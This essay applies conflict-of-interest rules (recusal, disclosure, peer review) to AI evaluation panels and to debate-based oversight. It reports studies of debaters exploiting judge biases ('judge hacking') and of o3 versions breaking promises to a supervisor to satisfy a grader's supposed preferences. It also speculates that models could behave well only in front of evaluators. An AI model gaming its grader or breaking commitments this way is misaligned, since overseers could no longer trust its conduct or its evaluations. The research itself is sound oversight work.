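Section 455 makes judges responsible for knowing their own finances and for removing themselves from cases. A dispute over a coal contract exposed the weakness of this arrangement. In 2002 a West Virginia jury awarded $50 million against the A.T. Massey Coal Company. While the case was heading for appeal, Massey's chief executive spent about $3 million supporting Brent Benjamin's campaign for the state's highest court, according to FIRE's *Caperton v. Massey*. Benjamin won by fewer than 50,000 votes, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2009).

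Benjamin refused several requests to step aside and joined a 3–2 majority that threw out the award. Before the court heard the case again, two of his colleagues recused themselves. CCBJ's *Supreme Court Watch* reports that Benjamin, then acting chief justice, chose their replacements. Massey won the rehearing by the same margin.

In *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that Benjamin should have stepped aside. The majority ruled that the risk of bias was too high by an objective standard, without finding that he was actually biased, because someone with a personal interest in the case had a large influence on who would judge it. An AI developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator has more direct influence than Massey's chief executive, who still needed voters to agree with him.

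West Virginia's court then heard the appeal without Benjamin and ruled for Massey again, so his earlier votes may have been honest. Removing him gave both sides a verdict they could accept without knowing his motives.

The parties to an American case can't agree to keep a judge who owns shares in one of them. If the only objection is that the judge might appear biased, they can waive it once the judge has put the reasons on the record. AI evaluations need a similar limit, because a developer would happily waive a conflict that favoured it, and the people its model might harm would have no say.

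In the EU, the Commission's staff may reject an applicant, or appoint the person but exclude them from particular discussions, drafts or votes. A declared interest doesn't automatically count as a conflict. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, who worked at OpenAI until 2024, and Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, which charges developers for evaluations. Neither connection clearly breaks the rule, since Brundage's job ended before his term began and a developer's contract would be with Apollo rather than with Hobbhahn. But the form covers both kinds of connection, and the Commission has to decide which tasks each expert can do.

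*The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), a letter to the Commission from the Irish civil liberties group ICCL, argues that conflicts must be eliminated rather than managed because AI companies have spent years funding academics and think tanks. It suggests that experts with conflicts could join a separate advisory forum instead. *AI model providers see EU Commission finalize panel of scientific experts* (Bertuzzi, 2025) describes the final rules as significantly different from the draft on conflicts of interest, but they still let the Commission manage conflicts case by case.

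Tech Policy Press' *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* defends a more permissive approach. Many of the best experts have had research grants or red-teaming contracts from industry, and the article argues that this is acceptable if enough members have no such ties and the panel is impartial as a group. That could work if members' interests bias them in different directions. If 20 of the panel's 60 members were inclined to protect developers, the other 40 would have to outvote them.

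Recusal can also change the result. The panel can send the AI Office a formal warning about a model, called a qualified alert, if a majority of its members agree. With 60 members, that takes 31 votes. If 12 members step aside without being replaced, the remaining 48 still need 31 votes, so the required share rises from just over half to 65%. A conflicted member who abstains therefore helps the developer almost as much as one who votes against the alert. The Commission keeps a reserve list to replace members it dismisses, but the regulation doesn't provide substitutes for members who sit out a single vote.

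### Why good faith isn't enough

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) gives reasons to doubt that conscientious judges will notice when an interest starts to affect their judgment. The researchers gave 139 professional auditors five difficult accounting cases. They told half to imagine that the company in each case had hired them, and the other half to imagine working for an outside investor. Auditors who imagined being hired by the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others.

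The cases were hypothetical, and the auditors had no real client to please. They had reasons to be careful. They had just left Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal, and they had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". Their own valuations of the disputed items also leaned towards the client, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

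A second experiment tested whether people believe their own biased judgments. The researchers put 112 people in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an adviser for each, and had them negotiate the sale of a company. The advisers gave their clients a public report and then valued the company in private. They earned an extra $3 if the private figure came within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation of $14 million.

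Sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their valuation by about $130,000, but it was $4.2 million below the experts'. So asking judges how biased they are and removing those who admit to a problem would probably miss most of the bias.

A fixed fee did not remove the gap. The researchers paid some advisers a flat $9, gave others a share of the client's gains, and offered the rest the prospect of future business. The three groups' private valuations did not differ significantly. But there were only about nine advisers for each combination of role and pay, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The $3 bonus for accuracy was also a weak incentive. Still, payment reform may reduce sincere bias less than it reduced deliberate false reporting in Gujarat.

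A third experiment varied how well the advisers knew their clients. Advisers who never met their clients leaned towards them by $1.4 million on average, compared with $3.5 million for the others, although this difference could also be chance. Of all the advisers in this experiment, 57% bet that they were within $1.5 million of the experts, but only 25% were. If advisers who never meet their clients do lean less, organisers could reduce bias by not telling evaluators who had hired them, though that would be hard with a well-known AI model.

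### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure is the usual alternative to recusal. The judge stays, and readers are supposed to allow for the interest. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this in a game with 147 students. Advisers examined jars of coins closely and suggested each jar's value to estimators, who saw it for about ten seconds from about a metre away. Estimators earned more when their estimates were accurate, and so did some advisers. Other advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. The researchers told only some estimators about this conflict.

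| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's answer | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

The jars contained $18.16 on average. Disclosure led conflicted advisers to raise their suggestions by another $4. Estimators trusted them less, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration. The average answer under disclosure was almost perfect only because very high and very low answers cancelled out. Individual estimators made larger errors, since they knew the advice was biased but not by how much.

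The researchers suggest that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect the listener to discount what they say, or because they feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examines both explanations again. A safety evaluator who has disclosed a shareholding could reason in either way without intending to deceive anyone.

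Cain's dissertation describes a follow-up with 261 people and real house prices. Each estimator kept the same adviser for four rounds, and advisers wrote out the disclosure by hand so that nobody would overlook it. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers suggested about $236,000 on average when their conflict was hidden and about $255,000 when it was disclosed. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000, whether or not they disclosed how they were paid.

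Other experiments had different results. *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) found that deception and mistrust were equally common with and without disclosure, and that advisers did not find deception more acceptable after disclosing. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used coin jars again and gave advisers a reputation to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

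Some researchers have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review experiments in which it reduced bias because advisers could lose their reputation or face a penalty, or because they remembered a professional duty to put clients first. They object that these experiments made lying unusually easy to identify. In one, the system automatically punished bad advice whenever the client asked for a penalty. Cain is defending his own earlier findings, but the objection is serious for AI evaluation, because if an evaluator approves a borderline model and nothing goes wrong, nobody may learn whether the approval was a mistake.

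In all of these experiments, the person who receives the advice can ignore it, but an interested judge's vote still counts in full after the judge discloses a shareholding. Disclosure protects the verdict only if someone uses it to remove the judge or recount the votes. It may also help earlier, if people sell their shares to avoid having to declare them.

### Competitors who judge each other

Excluding people with an interest is difficult when the competitors are also the judges. In *Peer Review and Competition in the Art Exhibition Game*, Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016) had people draw pictures on a computer, submit them to exhibitions and review each other's work. In the competitive version, artists whose pictures were accepted to an exhibition split a fixed prize, so each rejection left more money for those who got in.

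Competition made the pictures more varied, but it also made reviews less fair and reduced agreement among reviewers. The researchers collected 23,627 ratings from online workers who had no share in the prize. By these ratings, rejecting more pictures did not improve the exhibitions, because reviewers turned away good pictures as well as bad ones.

A judge's temptation to mark down a rival depends on how much doing so would help the judge's own entry. A NeurIPS reviewer who unfairly rejects one paper among many thousands hardly improves the chances of their own. If ten AI developers graded each other's models and only two could win a contract, each unfair grade would help the grader much more.

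In *Sum of Us*, Alon, Fischer and colleagues (2011) looked for a voting rule that would remove this temptation. In their model, each member of a group approves of some of the others, the rule chooses a fixed number of winners, and members care only about winning. They prove that no rule without randomness can be strategyproof and also guarantee winners with even a small fraction of the approvals that the best choice would have.

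The proof is short when there is one winner. Suppose A and B approve of each other and nobody else receives an approval. Any sensible rule must choose one of them, say A. If B hides a good opinion of A by withdrawing the approval, B becomes the only person with an approval, and the rule must choose B. If the rule had chosen B at the start, A could do the same.

Their solution divides the members into two groups at random and lets each group choose winners from the other, so no member's vote can affect their own chances. On average, the winners have at least a quarter of the approvals that the best possible set would have. With many winners and a suitable number of groups, the result comes close to the best possible.

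In the example of ten developers and two contracts, the organisers could split the developers into two groups of five and award one contract in each group. The two best models would be in the same group 44% of the time, and one of them would then lose out to a weaker model from the other group. Such mistakes would matter less if there were more contracts.

Partitioning the companies into groups removes only the graders' interest in their own company's success. Google owns part of Anthropic, so if the two companies were in different groups, Google's graders could profit by favouring Anthropic. The organisers could prevent this by putting linked companies in the same group, where they would not judge each other. They would find it harder to stop two unconnected companies from secretly agreeing to exchange good grades.

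### What exclusion costs

Removing interested judges also removes what they know. Suppose five people vote on whether a safeguard works. Three are outsiders, each independently right with probability p. The other two are experts who know the correct answer but own shares in the developer. In half of cases, the correct answer would also make the experts money, and both vote for it. In the other half, the correct answer is against their financial interest, and each expert independently votes for it with probability d.

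If the organisers exclude the experts, at least two of the three outsiders have to be right. The probability of that is

E = 3p² − 2p³.

If the experts stay and both vote correctly, the panel needs only one outsider to be right, with probability A = 1 − (1 − p)³. If both experts vote falsely, all three outsiders must be right, with probability B = p³. If the experts split, their votes cancel out and the outsiders decide, with probability E again. The full panel is therefore right with probability

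½A + ½[d²A + 2d(1 − d)E + (1 − d)²B].

With p = 0.8, the outsiders alone are right 89.6% of the time. If the experts always follow their interest, so that d = 0, the full panel is right 99.2% of the time when interest and truth agree and 51.2% when they don't. The average is 75.2%. Setting the two accuracies against each other and cancelling the common terms shows that keeping the experts is better when

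2pd > (2p − 1)(1 + d²).

At p = 0.8, this requires d to be above about 0.45, so the experts must vote against their own interest in nearly half of the cases where it conflicts with the truth. The last column of the table assumes that the experts talk first and always vote the same way, in which case d must exceed 2p − 1.

| Accuracy of each outsider | Experts excluded | Experts kept, d = 0 | d needed if experts decide separately | d needed if experts vote together |
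|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% | 57.6% | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 78.4% | 65.8% | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 89.6% | 75.2% | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 97.2% | 86.4% | 0.61 | 0.80 |

Excluding interested judges works well when outsiders can judge the question and badly when they do little better than guessing. This supports strict recusal for easy verdicts, such as whether a chatbot gave a rude answer, and more tolerance of conflicts in very technical ones. But the organisers rarely know d, and the experiments on auditors and advisers suggest that the experts don't know it either.

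Finding more outsiders may be better than either option. Five outsiders who are each right 80% of the time reach the correct verdict in 94.2% of cases. Experts would have to resist their interest about 66% of the time to do better. But adding outsiders won't help if they all miss the same flaw.

The assumption that the experts' interest matches the truth half the time also matters. Suppose 80% of safeguards work and the experts always vote to pass. With p = 0.8, the panel is then right 89.6% of the time with or without them, so a laboratory that looked only at overall accuracy would see no reason to remove them. But outsiders alone would pass 10.4% of the faulty safeguards, while the panel with experts would pass 48.8%.

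### Evidence without a vote

Organisers can keep much of the experts' knowledge by letting them give evidence but not vote. Suppose three outsiders are each right 60% of the time, and a good explanation from the experts raises this to 75%. Their majority vote would then be right in 84.4% of cases, up from 64.8%. If the experts voted instead and resisted their interest half the time, the panel would be right in 77.4% of cases.

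Experts who may not vote can still mislead the people who do. Suppose the experts' evidence raises each outsider's accuracy to 90% when the experts' interest agrees with the truth, but lowers it to 30% when it doesn't. The outsiders' verdict is then right only 59.4% of the time, which is worse than with no evidence. If the misleading evidence lowers each outsider's accuracy only to 50%, the verdict is right 73.6% of the time, and hearing the experts is worthwhile. So outsiders need to know about the experts' interest and, if possible, hear from someone who disagrees with them.

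The EU panel can hold hearings with outside stakeholders, and the Commission has to publish who took part and what the hearings concluded. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) also announced an advisory forum with members from industry, civil society and academia. These arrangements let companies explain their technology without giving them a vote on the panel. The same approach would answer the complaint that only bettors study a disputed Polymarket contract, since bettors could submit their evidence and leave the vote to others.

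### Hidden interests and self-judged recusal

No recusal rule works if the organisers don't know who the judges are. If UMA refused votes from wallets that held a bet on the dispute, voters could bet from another wallet. Requiring voters to prove their identity would help, but it would also drive away some honest voters who want privacy. Asking pseudonymous voters to sign a declaration would achieve less, because someone who lies can abandon the account and lose only what is in it.

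People whose identities are known also fail to disclose interests. Cain cites a survey of scientific articles that found a disclosure rate below 1%. Publishing declarations, as the EU does, lets journalists and competitors look for gaps, and the AI Office can dismiss an expert who hides an interest. Neither measure helps much against a private bet or an informal promise of a job.

Reviewers can also hide an agreement with each other. *Collusion Rings Threaten the Integrity of Computer Science Research* (Littman, 2021) described groups of researchers who told each other which papers they had submitted, asked to review those papers and then praised them. Conference software that compares employers and co-authors would miss such a group if its members had never worked together.

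When judges rule on their own recusal, an interest that affects their verdict can affect that ruling too. Benjamin wrote an opinion defending his refusal to step aside, and he may have believed it. Someone else should decide on recusal whenever possible, and a judge who steps aside should have no part in choosing a replacement.

### Tactical objections and small pools

A strict recusal rule gives the parties a way to remove judges they don't like. Suppose a field has six qualified evaluators, three of whom would pass a borderline model and three of whom would fail it. If the organisers draw a panel of three at random and the majority decides, the model has a 50% chance of passing. If the developer gets one strict evaluator removed by alleging a conflict, that chance rises to 70%. After a second successful objection, only one strict evaluator remains, and every possible panel will pass the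 model.

Courts have some protection against people using objections to remove judges they don't want, because the other side can answer the objection. The US Justice Department's *Judicial Disqualification* guidance also requires government lawyers to get written approval from a senior official before they ask a judge to step aside. A safety evaluation may have no opposing side, so the organisers should ask for evidence of a specific interest and have someone independent rule on the objection. Systems that exclude reviewers automatically are especially easy to abuse, because an author can avoid a demanding reviewer by falsely listing them as a close collaborator, without giving anyone a reason.

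Sometimes a recusal rule would exclude every available judge. American courts then apply the rule of necessity, which lets a judge with an interest hear a case if every possible replacement has one too. The Federal Judicial Center's guide to disqualification discusses this rule alongside a judge's duty to decide cases. In *United States v. Will* (1980), the Supreme Court used the rule to decide a dispute over federal judges' pay. AI developers will face the same problem when they hire translators to grade translation systems, because the translators compete with those systems.

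Choosing experts with opposite interests may then be better than excluding them. Suppose one of the two experts in the earlier example owns shares in the developer, and the other works for a competitor that would gain if the safeguard failed. Whatever the truth is, it suits one of them, who votes for it. The other votes for it with probability d. If that expert votes falsely, the two votes cancel out and the outsiders decide, so the panel's accuracy is

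d × A + (1 − d) × E.

This is never lower than E, the outsiders' accuracy on their own. With p = 0.8 and d = 0.5, it is 94.4%, compared with 89.6% without the experts. The result assumes that both experts know the truth and that their interests are actually opposed. Two competing developers might both prefer a lenient safety standard for the whole industry, and their experts would then push the verdict in the same direction.

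## What an interested judge does to debate and other scalable oversight

Two experts with opposite interests can correct each other if the people voting have no interest of their own. AI debate works similarly, with two AI systems in place of the experts and usually one human judge in place of the voters. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, but neither gains by exposing a judge's bias in its own favour.

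### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the rules of debate. Two systems, Alice and Bob, see the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. After training, the developer can skip the debate and use a model's opening answer.

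In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow the objections until one debater runs out of them, and needs no prior knowledge of passports.

Debate assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a debater does best by telling the truth, and a judge can settle questions far beyond his or her ability. Suppose Alice says that there are 78,498 prime numbers below one million and Bob disagrees. Alice has to say how many are in each half of the range, Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong, and they keep halving. After about 20 steps they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

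An interested judge could do little harm in a debate that ends with a check anyone can repeat. Debates about whether a safeguard works rarely end that way. After a few short rounds, the judge usually has to weigh two plausible cases, and a judge who owns shares in the developer can pick the wrong side without saying anything that others could prove false.

Irving and colleagues let debaters choose their own answers, even the same one, so that neither has to practise lying. This helps when the judge is honest, but if the judge reliably prefers a false answer, both debaters will learn to give it, leaving nobody to argue for the truth. The problem could also spread to debates the judge never sees, because the proposal saves human time by having a reward model decide most debates, and that model would learn the judge's preference.

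The judge in the original debate experiment was a program with nothing to gain. It had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels, and on its own it was right 59.4% of the time. Accuracy rose to 88.9% when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels and the dishonest one had to name its false answer in advance. Irving and colleagues worried that human judges might believe whatever they wanted to hear, and suggested a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges as one remedy.

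### From a judge's interest to a model's answer

Suppose a judge picks the true side of a debate 80% of the time. The odds are 4 to 1, and their logarithm is 1.39. Now give the judge an outside interest in the false side, and measure that interest by how much it lowers the log-odds. If t is the log-odds without the interest and w is the size of the interest, the judge picks the true side with probability

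1 / (1 + e^(w − t)).

An interest of 1.0 reduces the log-odds of a correct verdict to 0.39, so the judge is right about 60% of the time. An interest of 2.0 reduces them to −0.61, or about 35%. The table applies the same calculation to panels that decide by majority and to a model trained on the verdicts.

| Size of each judge's interest | One judge is right | Panel of 3 is right | Panel of 31 is right | Trained model gives the true answer |
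|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 90% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1.0 | 60% | 64% | 86% | 98% |
| 2.0 | 35% | 28% | 4% | 0.2% |

The judges on each panel all have the same interest but otherwise make independent mistakes. For the last column, the developer fits a reward model to many individual verdicts from such judges. Training starts from a model that gives both answers equally often and uses the same penalty (β = 0.1) as the earlier example of five raters.

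An interest of 1.0 makes the judge much less accurate but barely affects the model, because training makes the model almost certain to give the answer with even a modest advantage in reward. Beyond 1.39, training pushes the model towards the false side in the same way. As the interest grows from 1.3 to 1.5, the judge's accuracy falls from 52% to 47%, while the model's falls from 70% to 24%. A developer who tracked only the judge's accuracy could easily miss the sharp drop in the model's.

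Larger panels average out independent mistakes but not a shared interest. Once that interest exceeds 1.39, each judge is usually wrong, and adding judges makes a false verdict more likely.

If only some judges have the interest, the result depends on how hard the question is. In a very large panel whose disinterested members are right 80% of the time, the majority verdict becomes wrong once about two thirds of the judges have an interest of 2.0. If the disinterested members are right only 60% of the time, the verdict becomes wrong once 23% of the judges have that interest.

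Debate can therefore protect against an interested judge by making the truth easier to see. If hearing both sides raises a disinterested judge's accuracy from 60% to 80%, the interest needed to reverse the verdict rises from 0.41 to 1.39.

This calculation is optimistic because it treats the interest as fixed. Debaters trained against an interested judge can learn which arguments give that judge a respectable reason to reach the profitable verdict, such as the argument that a serious flaw is purely theoretical. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) calls a model's exploitation of its judge's biases "judge hacking".

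### Judges with strong beliefs

Many experiments have tested whether debate helps a judge who lacks information, with mixed results. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compares two experiments that used the same set of reading questions. Only one found that debate helped, and its researchers credited longer debates, judges who could not read the story themselves, and the judges' freedom to ask questions.

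Judges who already have an opinion pose a different challenge. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. The participants judged specific claims before and after two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides. In other sessions, they heard from a single AI adviser that argued for the true answer half the time.

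Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, and each group gained about 7 points. With the single adviser, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Skeptics improved with both methods, and their final accuracy was only 4.7 points higher with debate than with the single adviser, a difference that could be due to chance.

The comparison somewhat favours debate because the researchers chose 51 of the participants for the debates after watching them in the adviser sessions, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully. Some of debate's advantage may therefore come from better or more practised judges. Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges, so that test can't show whether debate would change the minds of people with strong views on climate.

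Carro and colleagues had each participant judge only one debate, which avoided the problem of practice. Their experiments involved 507 people and covered unfamiliar scientific topics, such as nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. About half of the judges began with a false general belief about their topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser did not improve it. The researchers wrote the true and false statements themselves and did not have experts check them.

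A simple majority vote among several judges was right 62.5% of the time after debate, and weighting votes by the judges' confidence raised this to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy. These results support using several judges, at least when their prior beliefs differ.

On the scale used above, 57.6% corresponds to log-odds of 0.31, and the 70.1% in the COVID-19 study to 0.85. The conversion is rough because these are averages over many people and questions, but it suggests that even a fairly small interest could outweigh what such judges learn from a debate.

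Persuasive style can also affect the verdict. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, showed 369 people debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or a misleading first impression. This moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not it was right, even though the judges earned a 50-cent bonus for naming the real culprit. The researchers had kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one AI judge, so other rewrites may have less effect.

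### Why money differs from belief

None of these experiments paid human judges for choosing a particular side regardless of the truth, so they don't show how well debate works when the judge has a financial interest. The results on prior beliefs may not predict this well.

Evidence can change a judge's belief about vaccines, and once the belief is gone, it no longer affects the verdict. But a shareholder who becomes convinced that the developer's model is unsafe still owns the shares. In the formula, better arguments raise t but don't reduce w.

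Researchers can also balance beliefs by recruiting people who disagree. This is harder with financial interests, which are often shared by a whole group, such as the staff of one developer or of a labeling firm that a developer partly owns. However, financial interests are easier to deal with once the organisers know about them, because a judge can sell shares before a debate but can't set aside a belief on request.

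A financial interest can also change what a judge sincerely believes. In the experiments on auditors and advisers, people's private valuations tended to favour their clients. A debate judge with shares might likewise sincerely find the profitable side more convincing. Debate could help with this kind of bias because an opponent points out evidence the judge would rather ignore. It would help much less with a judge who recognises the truth but votes for the profitable side anyway.

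AI judges told to hold a belief are loosely comparable to interested judges, because the instruction stays in place throughout the debate. Carro and colleagues told AI judges to hold a false general belief but to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% to 8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%, so neither model came close to overcoming the belief it was assigned.

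### Models that learn what their grader wants

An interested judge may affect how a model answers questions that the judge never decides, because the model could learn a general strategy of working out what its grader wants and supplying it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run, which included no safety training.

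The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents described an automated grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. For the other copy, the researchers swapped the two preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and had to choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task.

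An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader wanted the task finished, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader wanted honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. In log-odds, the effect of the grader's supposed preference grew from about 0.7 to 4.2.

Later versions also sided more with the grader against users or developers on harmless matters, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. When the documents set users against developers and did not mention a grader, the models' choices changed much less over the training run, so the models probably had not just become more responsive to everyone's wishes.

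If the grader has an outside interest, a model like this might serve that interest even on questions the grader never judged. The models in this experiment learned about the grader's preferences from documents rather than from rewards. A model that had read who owns its labeling firm could in principle favour that owner even if every label was honest, and inspecting the labels would not explain why. It might also behave well in front of an independent evaluator because it recognised that the evaluator wanted something else.

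Those possibilities go beyond what Højmark and colleagues showed. Their grader was a program with invented preferences, most tasks were short pieces of code, and the evidence of a trend came from a single training run. But their results give developers a reason to look for effects outside the questions that a conflicted grader handled. Retraining without that grader's labels would not remove what the model had learned about the grader from other sources.

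### Three rules at four points

The strengths of pay for agreement, stake-weighted voting and recusal depend on the kind of verdict. The table compares them at four points in AI development.

| Verdict | Rule | Protects against | How it could distort the result | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk preference labels | Pay for agreement | Careless raters | Exaggerates mild preferences | Questions with one right answer |
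| Bulk preference labels | Stake-weighted voting | Large numbers of free fake accounts | Favours wealthy raters' tastes | Tokens spread widely among users |
| Bulk preference labels | Recusal | Raters with ties to a developer | May leave an unrepresentative group | Knowledge of who the raters are |
| Expert grading | Pay for agreement | Graders who skip the work | Penalises the expert who finds a subtle mistake | Graders who can usually find mistakes |
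| Expert grading | Stake-weighted voting | Graders with nothing to lose | The richest grader outvotes the best | A later test of who was right |
| Expert grading | Recusal | Shareholders and competitors | Loses scarce knowledge | Enough competent outsiders |
| Rulings on red-team findings | Pay for agreement | A lone biased judge | Borderline cases get the customary answer | Criteria fixed before the attack |
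| Rulings on red-team findings | Stake-weighted voting | Cheap votes by outsiders | The developer can buy a pass | A reviewer who can take tokens away |
| Rulings on red-team findings | Recusal | Developers and attackers judging their own cases | Either side may object to strict judges | An independent person to rule on objections |
| Debate verdicts | Pay for agreement | Judges who don't read the debate | Rewards what judges expect others to believe | Judges who can follow the arguments |
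| Debate verdicts | Stake-weighted voting | Casual voters | Builds large holders' interests into the reward | A later truth to penalise against |
| Debate verdicts | Recusal | Judges with known interests | Leaves shared beliefs in place | Disclosure before the debate |

Paying raters to agree with each other subtly damages bulk preference labels, because a reward model infers the strength of a preference from how much raters disagree. If 60% of raters honestly prefer the shorter of two answers, the model gives that answer a reward 0.41 higher than the longer one. But paying raters to match the majority gives those who prefer the longer answer a reason to choose the shorter one. If the shorter answer's share rises to 95%, the gap in reward grows to 2.94, and the model treats a mild preference as an overwhelming one. Paying for agreement makes more sense for checks such as whether an answer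 is in the right language.

Individual recusal hearings would be too slow for thousands of raters, but software can handle many recusals. A developer can use it to avoid showing raters answers from their employer's models, just as conference software avoids assigning reviewers their colleagues' papers. Stake-weighted voting offers little benefit here, because owning more tokens doesn't make a rater's tastes more representative.

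Expert grading is harder when a whole profession has the same interest. Suppose translators expect each other to grade a machine's work harshly. Paying graders for agreeing with each other would then reward harshness, and if everyone with a conflict recused themselves, no translators would be left to grade. The developer could add people from outside the profession, such as bilingual customers who need the translated documents. They might miss fine points of style, but they can tell whether a contract or instructions make sense, and they have no translation jobs to protect.

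Recusal combined with appeals works best for red-team rulings. When a model is wrongly approved, there is often nobody to challenge the decision, but a bounty hunter who could lose a $25,000 prize has a strong reason to challenge a ruling against them. The developer has an equally good reason to challenge a false finding of danger. Both can give evidence to a panel that includes neither of them. This advantage is lost when the red-teamer is a salaried employee who doesn't want to argue with the company.

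Stake-weighted voting would be dangerous in the same setting. If a failed safeguard would delay a release and cost the developer $20 million, the developer could buy enough tokens to win the vote and sell them later. As with UMA, large deposits would offer little protection unless somebody could confiscate them after a false verdict.

In debate, a large tokenholder can influence training without holding a majority. Suppose the developer sets each debater's reward equal to its share of the votes. One holder with 30% of the tokens always votes for the false side, and the other voters are right 80% of the time. The true side's average share falls from 80% to 56%. If the other voters are right only 60% of the time, it falls from 60% to 42%, and the false side earns the larger reward on average.

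If debate judges earn money for agreeing with each other, training will reward whatever they think other people believe. Independent voting without such payments seems safer. Carro and colleagues found that it improved human verdicts, although they didn't test voters who had money at stake.

### When nobody can check the answer

The defences of Schelling-point oracles work best when people can look up the truth. When they can't, the answer everyone expects may be a shared mistake, and people may never establish the truth.

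Suppose judges who share a misconception hold 70% of the tokens, and the minority loses 10% of its tokens to the majority after each vote. After ten questions in a row affected by the misconception, the minority's share of the tokens falls from 30% to about 10%. With UMA's penalty of 0.1%, it would still be 29.7%. Larger penalties make bribery more expensive, but they also take power away from judges who are right when the majority is wrong.

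Training could then make the mistake more popular. A model that learns from these verdicts will repeat the false answer, and people who hear it from the model may become more confident that other judges will vote for it. The next vote would be closer to unanimous even though nobody had found new evidence.

Some mistakes are only discovered much later, such as when someone finds a security hole in a program a year after a judge decided it was secure. Organisers could withhold part of the judge's pay for a year in case this happens. But this mostly punishes judges who wrongly approve something. If a judge wrongly rejects a safe model, the developer may never release it, so nobody finds out. Delayed penalties would therefore encourage judges to reject too much, which may be tolerable for a very dangerous capability but not for ordinary software.

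Recusal depends on facts about the judge, such as whether they own shares, which an organiser can find out without knowing whether the model is safe. This makes it the most suitable of the three rules for verdicts that nobody can check. It does not prevent honest mistakes, so it still needs to be combined with other safeguards.

### Combining safeguards

Suppose each judge in a pool would be right about a faulty model 80% of the time, but one in five has an interest of 2.0 in passing it. If the developer can pick a panel of three, it will choose only interested judges, and the panel will reach the correct verdict just 28% of the time. Random assignment raises this to about 80%, and a pool with no interested judges would reach 90%.

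Random assignment prevents the developer from choosing its judges, but it doesn't make them agree. *Man and machine* (2026) describes research on asylum and immigration cases that found extreme differences between judges even though courts assigned the cases at random. A safety verdict could similarly depend on which judge is assigned, which is another reason to use several.

Blinding adds some protection. If the interested judges recognise the developer only half the time and otherwise judge fairly, the random panel's accuracy rises from 80% to 85%. Blinding works less well for a famous model, and the debaters could reveal the developer's name if that helped them win, so organisers would need to check the transcripts.

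Hidden checks can find interested judges whom nobody has identified. Suppose each judge decides 20 cases with known answers, without knowing that they are tests, and the correct answer in every case would hurt the developer. A disinterested judge gets about 16 right, and a judge with an interest of 2.0 gets about 7. Requiring at least 12 correct answers would exclude about 1% of the disinterested judges and 98% of the interested ones, which would bring the panel's accuracy back to about 89%. The same test would exclude fewer than half of the judges with an interest of 1.0.

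The checks must look like real cases and involve the developer in question, since the judge may be fair about every other company. They also need to be hard enough, because on an easy question that a disinterested judge gets right 95% of the time, an interest of 2.0 lowers accuracy only to 72%. Organisers can make harder checks by planting a flaw in a proof or a safeguard and recording where it is. However, judges who learn to recognise planted flaws could behave well on the checks but not on real cases.

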